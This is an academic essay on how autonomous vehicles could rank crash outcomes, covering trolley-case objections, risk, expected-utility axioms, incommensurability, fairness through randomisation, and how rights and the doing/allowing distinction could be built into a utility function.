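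In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an AV brakes, the motorcycle will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the AV accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. A car designed only to minimise harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, in which case something other than the amount of harm must matter.

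A single counterexample, however rare, is enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that harm is the only thing that ever matters. Replying that real crashes have features the example leaves out, like who caused the danger, doesn't rescue that claim, because those features are more things other than harm that matter.

The comparison with gases is weaker when the aim is to build a self-driving car. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law and correct for it, but no instrument measures how far a real crash departs from a trolley case. Keeling assumes that a property works in roughly the same way in real crashes and trolley cases unless there is good reason to think otherwise. That seems a reasonable starting point, but a property could matter a great deal when everything else is equal and very little when the people involved share the blame. The motorcyclist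 example also suggests that running someone down is worse than failing to save someone, but not how much worse, and a planner that uses a single score needs that number.

### Risk and certainty

Nyholm and Smids object that trolley cases call for the wrong type of reasoning. In their example, a heavy truck veers into the path of an AV with five passengers. The AV can stay in its lane, which would kill all five, or swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian. But the AV can't be sure of either outcome. It doesn't know how heavy the truck's load is or exactly how slippery the road is. The truck driver might steer back or brake half a second before the impact, and the pedestrian might jump out of the way. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Many people may think it wrong to hit the pedestrian if death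 is certain, but Nyholm and Smids suggest that many would accept a 1% risk of death to save the five.

Keeling replies that trolley cases concern only the utilities in an expected utility calculation. Uncertainty is a further problem, but there is little point in discussing expected utility before settling what utility is.

The truck example can test this reply. Suppose staying in the lane is certain to kill all five passengers, and give each of their deaths a cost of 1. Let k be the cost of killing the pedestrian. If swerving kills the pedestrian with probability p and harms nobody else, its expected cost is p × k, compared with 5 for staying in the lane. Someone who refuses to swerve when the pedestrian's death is certain must have a k above 5. Someone willing to swerve when the risk is 1% must have a k below 500. Any k between 5 and 500 fits both judgments, so Keeling is right to the extent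 that a person can change their answer as the risk falls without changing their method of reasoning.

But the version with certain death shows only that k is above 5. Answering the question about a 10% risk narrows the range further, because the planner should swerve if k is below 50 and stay in its lane if k is above 50. So we can't settle utility first and add risk afterwards. Cases without risk can help identify what belongs in the function, but judgments about gambles determine how far apart the outcomes are, as they did for the cyclist's broken leg.

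Davnall also rejects the separation, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small risk that construction workers will die. If we describe this as a choice between outcomes, the city is trading a few lives for a lot of sports entertainment, which sounds monstrous. People actually disagree about how much to spend on construction safety, and that question disappears if the risk is left out.

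A defender of Keeling could include the risk in the description of the outcome, so that "nobody died, but the builders took reckless chances" ranks below "nobody died, and the builders were careful". Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to allow this. Doing so would also address Nyholm and Smids's question of why exposing someone to a risk can be wrong even if no harm results. But trolley cases contain no risk, so we can't use them to judge how bad it is to impose one.

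### A long series of small decisions

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley problem misrepresents how an AV decides. A person at a railway switch makes one choice with known results, while an AV makes a continuous series of choices. Roff expects AV software to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. It suits a game like noughts and crosses, where the software can observe the whole board. In a POMDP, the software can't observe the true state and has only sensor readings that give clues about it. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates this belief after every reading.

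Suppose, using invented figures, that an AV is approaching a pedestrian at the kerb and estimates a 10% chance that they are about to cross. The pedestrian then glances at the road. If 80% of people who are about to cross do this, and only 20% of the others do, the chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The AV might slow down a little, which makes a crash less likely and gives it time to collect more data. A moment later, it updates the estimate and chooses again.

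A rule that says what to do for every belief is called a policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

V(b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

V(b) is the value of starting from belief b, E is the expected value, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Finding the best policy exactly often takes too much computation, so engineers use approximations, and the car's actions may not be the best even under its own reward function.

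When a crash becomes unavoidable, who is in danger depends partly on dozens of earlier decisions about speed and position. Roff adds that a car that learns from experience would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of practice runs to learn what to do in a trolley case, and that somebody would have to specify the right answer in advance, since it can't be derived from the mathematics.

This is a good argument against picturing a single dramatic moment of choice, but it doesn't dispose of the question about the utility function. A POMDP needs a reward for every step, including steps on which people get hurt, and solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Spreading the decision over time makes the function more important, because the same numbers now affect the whole trip. Roff accepts much of this and calls for close scrutiny of the objectives engineers choose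 and how they settle conflicts between them, but denies that this is a return to the trolley problem.

Keeling replies separately to the objection that learning software can't follow a philosopher's rules by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian can believe that the right action is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to be kind and grateful instead of calculating, because that may lead to better consequences. Similarly, an account of what matters in a crash could guide designers without appearing in the car's code. Keeling concedes that the objection succeeds against philosophers who want the car itself to compare everyone's chances of survival, since the car often won't know those chances or even how many people are involved.

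The distinction is sound, and it means that a correct utility function could be useful even if no car ever calculated it. But the criterion still has to influence how the car behaves. Designers could use it to choose rewards and training examples, or to grade the car's behaviour in simulated crashes. To grade two crashes, they have to decide which was worse, so they still have to rank outcomes, though with more time and better information than the car has.

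### The statistical trolley problem

Small choices on ordinary trips can also determine who dies. When an AV passes a cyclist, leaving the cyclist more space brings it closer to oncoming traffic. Any one trip is unlikely to hurt anyone, but over millions of trips, a slightly different lane position or slightly earlier braking shifts deaths from one group of people to another. Writers on AVs call this the statistical trolley problem.

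In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of self-driving cars passes cyclists 100 million times a year, and its designers can choose among three positions.

| Position when passing | Cyclists killed per year | People in cars killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 cm further from the cyclist | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 cm further from the cyclist | 10 | 30 | 40 |

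Moving over by 20 cm lowers a cyclist's risk of death by 1.5 in 10 million each time a car passes, a change too small for any cyclist to notice. Over a year, it saves 15 cyclists but kills 10 more people in cars. A planner that minimises total deaths therefore moves over by 20 cm. One that gives people in cars more than 1.5 times the weight of cyclists stays in the centre of the lane, and one that gives cyclists more than twice the weight of people in cars moves over by 40 cm.

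The objections to trolley cases are much weaker here. Himmelreich's argument doesn't apply, because the car is under full control and any crash can be avoided. The choice is a policy for a long series of uncertain situations. Roff thinks AV decisions should be understood this way, as do Nyholm and Smids. Nyholm and Smids also note that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify as a plan made in advance than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency.

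Requiring AVs to be safer overall wouldn't settle which of the three positions to choose. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote the German ethics code for automated driving, which says that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they promise at least to reduce harm. If human drivers would have caused 60 deaths while passing the same cyclists, all three positions would meet that standard.

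Choosing a lane position still differs from a trolley case in some ways. Nobody can say in advance which cyclist will die, and many people cycle on some days and drive on others, so they carry both risks. Someone might reasonably accept a policy that adds a tiny risk to every trip but object to a car that steers at a particular person. The effects can also be hard to detect. In a fleet a hundredth of the size, the expected number of cyclist deaths would be 0.3 a year in the centre of the lane and 0.15 in the next position, so it could take decades of crash records to distinguish the two positions.

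### Trade-offs nobody wrote down

Google's engineers were considering choices like these more than a decade ago. A 2014 patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, between a large truck and a small car, that moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. If many AVs did this, people in small cars would probably have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. A 2015 Google patent describes a car waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. To decide whether to change lanes for a better view, the car multiplies the size of each possible harm or benefit by its probability. These patents are not evidence that Google's cars behave this way on the road.

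In these designs, an engineer could open the file and read the weights, but planners that learn from recorded driving may have no such file. If the software learns to pass cyclists by copying people, it picks up whatever balance those drivers struck between the cyclist's safety and their own, without anyone stating it. Roff warns that such data may reflect human biases. For example, drivers at crossings yield less readily to some groups of pedestrians than to others, and a car that imitates them may do the same.

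Public accounts of early crashes mostly concern errors in detection and prediction. Nyholm describes a Google car that collided with a bus in 2016, after which the company promised to improve how its software predicted the behavior of buses. Later that year, a man died when his Tesla hit a white truck that its sensors hadn't properly distinguished from the bright sky. The Tesla was running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, so it wasn't an AV in the sense used here. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. None of these accounts describes a car that weighed one person's life against another's. That fits the critics' view that better detection matters more than better moral weights, although three crashes from 2016 and 2018 can't show how often cars face such choices today.

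Companies have good reason not to announce their weights. Nyholm recounts that in 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, because a car should save the life it can be sure of saving. After a public outcry, he said his words had been taken out of context, and the company took the position that it had not decided. His argument has some merit, because a car often has better information about its own occupants than about anyone outside. But a good chance of saving several strangers can be worth more than the certainty of saving one passenger.

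When a company won't or can't state its weights, outsiders can try to infer them from how its cars drive. In the cyclist example, a fleet that stays in the centre of the lane acts as if people in cars count at least 1.5 times as much as cyclists. The same fleet might brake for pedestrians in a way that implies the opposite preference. If the software learned the two behaviours from different examples, there may be no single set of weights that explains both.

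## Which moral rankings can be written as a utility function

If a fleet's driving fits no single set of weights, the fleet may be badly designed. It's also possible that the correct all-things-considered ranking of crashes fits no utility function, in which case no designer could do better. Mathematicians have worked out a short list of conditions that determine which rankings have a utility function.

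### From rankings to numbers

A moral ranking of a finite set of options can be written as a utility function when it compares every pair of options (completeness) and contains no cycles (transitivity). Each option's score can then be the number of options ranked below it. If braking is best, swerving left and swerving right tie, and accelerating is worst, the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 0.

Counting the worse options fails when the list of options is infinite, because an option may have infinitely many others below it. We can instead give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and score each option by adding up the weights of all the options worse than it. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score is finite. A better option always scores higher because its score includes all the weights counted for the worse option, plus the worse option's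 own weight.

Some sets, such as the probabilities between 0 and 1 or the possible steering angles of a car, are too large for even an endless list. A complete and transitive ranking of such a set may have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that the function exists if the options consist of ordinary measurements, such as speeds and positions, and the ranking is continuous. Continuity means roughly that a tiny change to an option can't move it above options that were clearly better.

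Some philosophers reject transitivity. Larry Temkin argues that different features can matter in different comparisons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speed matters most when someone compares cars A and B, safety when they compare B and C, and beauty when they compare A and C, so they may judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A crash planner would have the same problem if it compared swerving left with swerving right by deaths, swerving right with braking by fault, and braking with swerving left by traffic law. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, since the value of a fully described option can't depend on what we compare it with.

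There is also a practical argument for transitivity. Someone with circular preferences will pay a little to trade C for A, then accept B for A and C for B, and end up where they started with less money. For a planner that recalculates many times a second, the loss would be road and tyre grip, because there would always be a better path to switch to. (Limits on how far small harms to many people can outweigh a large harm to one can also produce cycles.)

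### The axioms of expected utility

These functions are only ordinal, but a planner that averages utilities weighted by probability needs a cardinal one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a cardinal function requires two further axioms, both about gambles.

| Axiom | Condition on the ranking | What it demands of a crash choice |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other | A verdict on every pair, such as one death against three people paralysed |
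| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | No circle in which left beats right, right beats braking and braking beats left |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A chance of a death so small that it is no worse than a certain dented door |
| Independence | Replacing one prize in a gamble with another at least as good never makes the gamble worse | If two paths carry the same 30% chance of the same pile-up, only the other 70% can decide between them |

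If a ranking of all gambles over a finite set of outcomes meets these four axioms, some utility function always gives better gambles higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so a ranking that breaks any of the axioms can't be a ranking by expected utility. Anyone who thinks ranking crashes by expected utility gives wrong answers therefore has to reject at least one axiom.

### One death or three paralysed?

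Suppose one path will kill a pedestrian and another will leave three people paralysed, one of them also with a broken wrist, and even after long thought neither outcome seems worse. If the two were equally bad, removing the broken wrist would make the second outcome better than the first. But most people who were torn before would still be torn. If they are right, neither of the original outcomes is worse, and they aren't equally bad either. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

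Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one. Philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

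The simplest reply is that there is a ranking and we just don't know it. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Broome thinks apparent cases of incommensurability are vague in this way. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, likewise objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is indeterminate.

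James Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed instead that such options are roughly equal. In Parfit's example, a poet and a novelist compete for a prize and neither is worse. A second poet is slightly better than the first but still not better than the novelist. Chang thinks some options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the last, and the final one is clearly less creative than Mozart. If such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

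If we are merely ignorant of which path is better, a correct utility function exists and we only have to find it. If "better" is vague, there are many functions, one for each way of making the word precise, and none of them is the correct one. Rough equality and parity don't allow a utility function, since under both, a small improvement to one path may still not make it better than the other. They do offer a way to justify choosing either path.

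The fact that a car took the left path doesn't show that the left path was better, so a moral ranking can be incomplete even though the car always does something. Completeness would be automatic if we defined preference as choice, as some economists do. A designer can still fill in the gaps. If the ranking of a finite set of options has gaps but no cycles, some function gives each option a higher value than every option it is better than. The function will also rank pairs that morality leaves open, so two designers could build cars that act differently without either making a moral mistake. This seems good enough for building a car.

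The alternative is to keep all the acceptable functions and use the whole set to choose. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 1 and a paralysis as a loss of between 0.2 and 0.5. The path that kills the pedestrian then has a loss of 1, and the path that paralyses three people has a loss of between 0.6 and 1.5. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow any option that is best on at least one acceptable function, so he would permit either path.

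A more cautious rule picks the option whose worst score is least bad. The worst scores are 1 for killing the pedestrian and 1.5 for paralysing the three people, so the car kills the pedestrian. But a paralysis could just as well be the unit. A death then counts as between 2 and 5 paralyses, the worst scores become 5 and 3, and the car paralyses the three people. The moral judgments are the same both times, so the rule's answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

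When options are incomparable, a series of choices that each seem permissible can lead to a result worse than the starting point. Raz's clarinettist could switch to a slightly worse legal career, which is still incomparable with music, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the original one. A car that recalculates its path could likewise switch from the path towards the pedestrian to the path towards the three people and back, braking later each time. Broome answers that choosing law over music also means choosing it over any worse career in music, so someone who switches again has to disown the earlier choice. A simple equivalent in software is for the planner to store its earlier choice and leave it only for a clearly better path.

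### Deaths first, damage second

Many people would say that property damage should never outweigh a death. If deaths decide and damage only breaks ties, deaths have lexical priority. When the outcomes are certain, such a ranking can have a utility function. Let D be the number of deaths and d the damage in euros, and suppose that no crash causes more than €10 million of damage. Then this cost function works:

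cost = D + d / 20,000,000

The damage term never exceeds 0.5, so it can't outweigh a death, but it still separates crashes with the same number of deaths.

Now suppose that the ranking first compares the probability of a death, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and uses damage only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but Debreu's argument shows that it has no utility function. Suppose it had one. For each probability, take one option with no damage and one with €1,000 of damage. The option with no damage must have higher utility, which leaves a gap between the two utilities on the number line. Gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, because any option with a lower probability of death has higher utility than any option with a higher one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each probability would have a fraction of its own. The fractions can be arranged in an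 infinite list, so the probabilities could be too, but no such list can contain every number from 0 to 1.

No engineer will run into this problem, because computers store probabilities to a limited number of digits. If the software rounds to the nearest millionth, it can use

cost = 1,000,000 × p + d / 20,000,000

where p is the probability of a death. One extra step in probability adds 1 to the cost, and damage adds at most 0.5, so the function matches the lexical ranking exactly. But a car using it would cause €10 million of damage to lower someone's risk of death by one in a million. Here the utility function exists and the ranking itself is hard to defend.

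The first formula has the opposite problem when the planner averages over uncertain outcomes. It then values a death at €20 million, although it never trades a death for money when outcomes are certain. A 1% chance of a death has an expected cost of 0.01, the same as €200,000 of damage, so the car would run that risk to avoid a €1 million loss.

The continuity axiom requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome be worth taking for a minor gain. People take such a risk when they cross a street to pick up a $10 note, since they have a tiny chance of being hit by a car. Many of them still reject the axiom at first, because they think they would never gamble their life for $10. Anyone who sends an AV to collect groceries accepts a similar trade on behalf of everyone along the route.

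Someone who still wants lexical priority could assign infinite disutility to a death. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing among three medicines for a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The third is obviously the right choice, but any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so all three come out equally bad. A car's planner would likewise rate every path equally bad on every trip, since each path carries some chance of a death.

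Smith avoids the tie by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of one, and using the later numbers only to break ties in the earlier ones. The doctor can then choose the third medicine. But a one-in-a-million risk of death still outweighs any amount of damage. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories with lexical priorities tend to become irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once risk is involved. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that such theories can still give satisfactory guidance. According to Smith, the key idea is to ignore risks below some threshold.

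Ignoring risks below a threshold works badly for a fleet. In the earlier example of cars passing cyclists, moving over by 20 cm changed a cyclist's risk by 1.5 in 10 million each time. A planner that ignored risks below one in a million would treat the lane positions as equally safe, although the choice affected how many people died each year. Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. That probably wouldn't help here, because it isn't very abnormal for a car to hit a cyclist it passes too closely.

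For deaths and property damage, then, giving up continuity seems a high price for a principle that few people follow on the road.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, Ana or Ben, who have equal claims to be spared. Neither death would be worse than the other. Even so, many people think that tossing a coin would be better than simply picking one, because a toss gives both of them a chance. Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which relied on the axioms of expected utility. The contradiction takes two lines:

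1. Ana's death and Ben's death are equally bad, so by independence an even gamble between them is exactly as bad as Ben's death for certain.
2. Fairness makes the even gamble better than Ben's death for certain.

No choice of numbers can represent this ranking. If each death has a disutility of 1, the toss has an expected disutility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as hitting Ben.

Some people also want machines to toss a coin. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, had participants earn money through a tedious task, then put one of them in charge of a group of four. This person had to cancel one member's earnings, cancel the earnings of the two others, or let a computer choose between those options with equal probability. When the money was real, 46% let the computer choose and 48% cancelled one person's earnings. When it was hypothetical, 34.6%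 let the computer choose and 55.8% cancelled one person's earnings. Fear of responsibility doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since half of a separate group of raters judged randomising the most moral choice. The researchers also found support for randomising in a survey about a self-driving car.

These answers conflict with independence even more sharply than Diamond's case does. If losing one person's earnings is better than losing two people's, independence implies that an even gamble between them is worse than the first, because half the time it produces the second. Anyone who thinks the gamble is better than both rejects independence. But the real-money version of the experiment had only 50 deciders, and average earnings were €8.70, so it is weak evidence of how many people would flip a coin to choose between one death and two.

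Broome replies that Diamond has described the outcomes in too little detail. "Ben dies after a fair toss" and "Ben dies because the car picked him" are different outcomes, because only the second is unfair. If a death after a fair toss has a utility of −1 and a death without one has a utility of −1.1, the toss has an expected utility of −1, picking either pedestrian has a utility of −1.1, and the preference for the toss satisfies independence.

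Unfairness can't be the only thing that counts. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that Broome thinks fairness concerns only how people with claims are treated relative to each other, so it is perfectly satisfied even if nobody gets anything. By that standard, a car that killed both Ana and Ben would be perfectly fair. A weighted score still ranks killing both as worse than killing one, since two deaths subtract 2 and the unfairness of picking one person subtracts only 0.1.

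If outcomes can be distinguished as finely as we like, any behaviour maximises some utility function, and saying that a car maximises one rules nothing out. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three, but the smallest when only the two smaller ones are on offer. These choices look inconsistent. Calling the slices "largest", "next-to-largest" and "smallest" removes the apparent inconsistency, but only because the two choices then have too few options in common for the consistency condition to apply. A designer could similarly treat "braking when a swerve was possible" and "braking when it wasn't" as different outcomes.

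Baccelli and Mongin also test the strategy on a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have 100 million francs for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. A common response is to count regret as part of the outcome when someone gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune. Baccelli and Mongin develop this idea into a proper theory of regret or disappointment and find that it can keep the axiom or reproduce the preferences, but not both.

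Broome's outcomes are also hard to fit into the theorem, because it requires a ranking of every gamble over them. One of these gambles gives a 90% chance of "Ana dies after a fair toss" and a 10% chance of "Ben dies after a fair toss", but a fair toss would give each of them a 50% chance of dying.

For a car, redescription still seems reasonable if the designer states the unfairness and its weight in advance, rather than adding a new distinction after every counterexample. The planner then has to account for how it chose as well as who gets hurt. This is feasible because, as Bodenschatz and colleagues point out, investigators could check the program code to see whether a choice was random.

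A ranking can also give up independence but keep a single score. The Munich planner's formula does this by penalising differences in risk as well as bad outcomes. If the car picks Ben, the two risks are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a difference of 1. If it tosses a coin, both risks are 0.5, so the average is the same but the difference is zero. With any positive weight on equality, the toss gets the better score. A single score can therefore accommodate Diamond's objection, which counts against averaging the utilities of outcomes.

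### Theorems about adding people

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have utility functions in the strict sense at all. The argument relies on theorems from population ethics, which asks how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. One of the simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible conditions:

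- Quality: some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a well-off group lives alongside enough badly off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level between the two.
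- Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

The four conditions conflict. Suppose the people with very good lives in the first condition become slightly better off, and a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living are added. By dominance addition, the new population is no worse. If everyone then has the same welfare, slightly above that of the added people, the result is again no worse, by inequality aversion. Raising everyone's welfare by a tiny amount makes the result better, by egalitarian dominance. This huge population of lives barely worth living is therefore better than the original one, which the quality condition rules out. So no complete and transitive ranking, and therefore no utility function, can satisfy all four conditions.

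Very little of this conflict applies to crashes, because a crash doesn't add anyone to the population. A pedestrian who dies has a shorter life but still belongs to the set of people who have lived. With that set fixed, dominance addition reduces to the harmless claim that making everyone better off isn't worse, and the quality condition follows from egalitarian dominance. Adding up welfare satisfies all the remaining conditions. For example, if ten people have a welfare of 100 and the others have 10, giving everyone 20 instead produces at least as high a total when there are 80 or more others. The conflict would return if a designer counted a victim's possible future children, but the injury models described earlier count only people already on the road.

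Eckersley's main examples are weapons, criminal justice and the allocation of medical resources. The paper calls the situations in which a car could knowingly act on a trolley problem a "tiny portion of possibility space". Eckersley rejects the objection that the theorems don't apply to small-scale decisions, arguing that the same tensions already affect bureaucracies and the software that supports them. That is plausible for a health service whose budget affects who is born. The part of the paper relevant to crashes is a broader conjecture that competing goals such as freedom, fairness and welfare will produce similar impossibilities. This may be true, but the theorems about population size don't prove it.

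Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the system treat some pairs of options as incomparable. If the conditions form a cycle, at least two comparisons must stay open, because the others would settle a single open one by transitivity. The other way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the n conditions in the cycle, so the conditions' chances of being broken add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a chance of 1/n or more, which is at least 25% for Arrhenius's four conditions.

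A system with an uncertain objective also needs a rule for acting when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, searching for a clearly better action, choosing at random or treating the options as equally good. Half a second before an impact, a car has no time to ask anyone and little time to search. If it does nothing, it stays on its current path, which may be one of the options it can't rank. Treating the options as equally good brings back the small-improvement problem, because the death would then be exactly as bad as three people paralysed, both with and without the broken wrist. A random choice is quick, and it may also be fair if the people in danger have equal claims.

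## Rights, duties and fault as terms in the function

A ranking can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still ignore rights and fault, because the axioms don't specify which features of a crash belong in the description of an outcome. Counting only deaths can miss such features, as in Keeling's example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. Suppose the crowd has five people in it. If the AV brakes, five people die, but if it accelerates into the rider to deflect the skid, only one does, so a planner that minimises deaths must hit the rider. Keeling uses the example against de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who regard avoiding harm as the chief safety goal for both human drivers and machines. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the AV to kill the rider.

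### Killing and letting die

Keeling's explanation is that the AV would do harm by accelerating but would merely allow harm by braking. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* similarly criticises contractarian approaches because they can lead to a rule of minimising harm, which ignores Foot's distinction between negative and positive rights and the claims that the people involved may have.

Woollard illustrates the distinction with two cases in *The New Trolley Problem*. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can only get past in time by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but would then reach the hospital too late. In both cases, Bob must choose between his own life and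 Victor's, yet it seems wrong to push the boulder and permissible to drive on.

On Woollard's account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts links the agent's behaviour to the harm. These are mostly positive facts, such as that Bob pushed the boulder and that it rolled. When Bob drives on, his only link to Victor's death is a negative fact, that his car wasn't in the way. By this test, an AV that continues into five pedestrians kills them, because its own motion does the damage. Teaching notes from the University of Colorado make the same point that a moving car will arguably do harm whichever way it goes. Many standard crash dilemmas therefore don't involve letting anyone die. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters when the danger comes from someone else and the AV could get in the way, as with the motorcyclist.

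Woollard doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to driverless cars in the same way as it does to people, because the immediate agent is a machine, and on the traditional view machines aren't moral agents. Part of the case for the distinction is that running someone over intrudes on a body that belongs to them, which seems equally true whoever or whatever is driving. The other part is that a duty to rescue someone would intrude on what belongs to the rescuer. But an empty driverless car has no life to lose. If it could save someone by parking in front of a boulder, the only damage would be to its owner's property, which is a poor reason to let the person die. Woollard concludes that how the distinction applies depends partly on what people expect of driverless cars and on the conditions for allowing them on the road, some of which society has yet to negotiate.

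### Kamm's principle

A penalty for killing isn't enough to explain our judgments about trams. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, even though this means killing someone rather than letting five die. But they think it wrong to push a fat man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm distinguishes these cases by how the death relates to the rescue. Killing one person may be justified if the event that kills them also saves the greater number, but not if it is merely a causal means to saving them. Turning the tram saves the five and, as a consequence, kills the one. On the bridge, the five survive because the tram hits the man.

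The principle seems to forbid accelerating into the motorcyclist, because the crowd survives only if the AV hits the rider. But the case differs from the bridge case in that the rider, unlike the harmless fat man, is part of what is about to hit the crowd, so someone could describe the impact as turning a threat aside. Keeling thinks designers should discuss considerations like Kamm's principle, but doesn't defend the principle itself.

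### Consequentializing

To include such distinctions in a utility function, a designer can use a method that philosophers call consequentializing, which means rewriting a theory of rights or duties as the maximising of some ranking of outcomes. James Dreier's summary is that we take the features the theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains the procedure, which has four steps:

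1. List the features that make actions wrong according to the theory, such as killing or breaking a promise.
2. Describe each outcome broadly, as everything that would be true if the agent performed the action, including the action itself.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible action above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives.
4. Tell the agent to choose the action with the highest-ranked outcome.

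Keeling's formal model shows how this works for a car. It begins with a set of possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ. The rider might regain control in one world and keep sliding in another, and the AV doesn't know which world is the actual one. An action a leads to an outcome xᵢ in each world ωᵢ. The AV's degree of belief in that world is cr(ωᵢ), and u gives each outcome a number. The AV chooses the action with the highest value of

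Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

This is the expected utility formula in different notation. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to distinguish a pedestrian whom the car killed from one whom it allowed to die. Two actions with the same outcomes in every world are equivalent in this model, so any moral difference between actions has to appear in the description of an outcome.

Suppose a utility function subtracts 1 unit for each person the agent lets die, 3 for each person the agent kills as a side effect, and 10 for each person the agent kills as a means. These numbers are invented, and "side effect" here covers deaths that Kamm's principle may permit.

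| Case | Don't intervene | Intervene | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | Let five die: −5 | Kill one as a means: −10 | Brake |
| Tram driver | Kill five as a side effect: −15 | Kill one as a side effect: −3 | Turn |
| Bystander at the switch | Let five die: −5 | Kill one as a side effect: −3 | Turn |
| Fat man on the bridge | Let five die: −5 | Kill one as a means: −10 | Don't push |
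| Surgeon | Let five die: −5 | Kill one as a means: −10 | Don't operate |

The function gives the familiar verdict in all five cases, whereas minimising deaths would mean intervening every time. The function doesn't rule out killing entirely, since the AV would accelerate to save a crowd of eleven, but a larger penalty would make the constraint stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a theory that allows killing an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more. A function can represent this theory by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die.

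### Whose killings count?

Rights are harder to represent when an agent could violate one right to prevent several other violations. Suppose an AV could stop two reckless drivers from each killing someone, but only by killing a pedestrian as a means. If the utility function subtracts 10 for every killing, whoever commits it, the AV maximizes utility by killing the pedestrian, because it loses 10 instead of 20. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He held that rights are side constraints, so a person's right not to be killed forbids killing them even to prevent two other killings.

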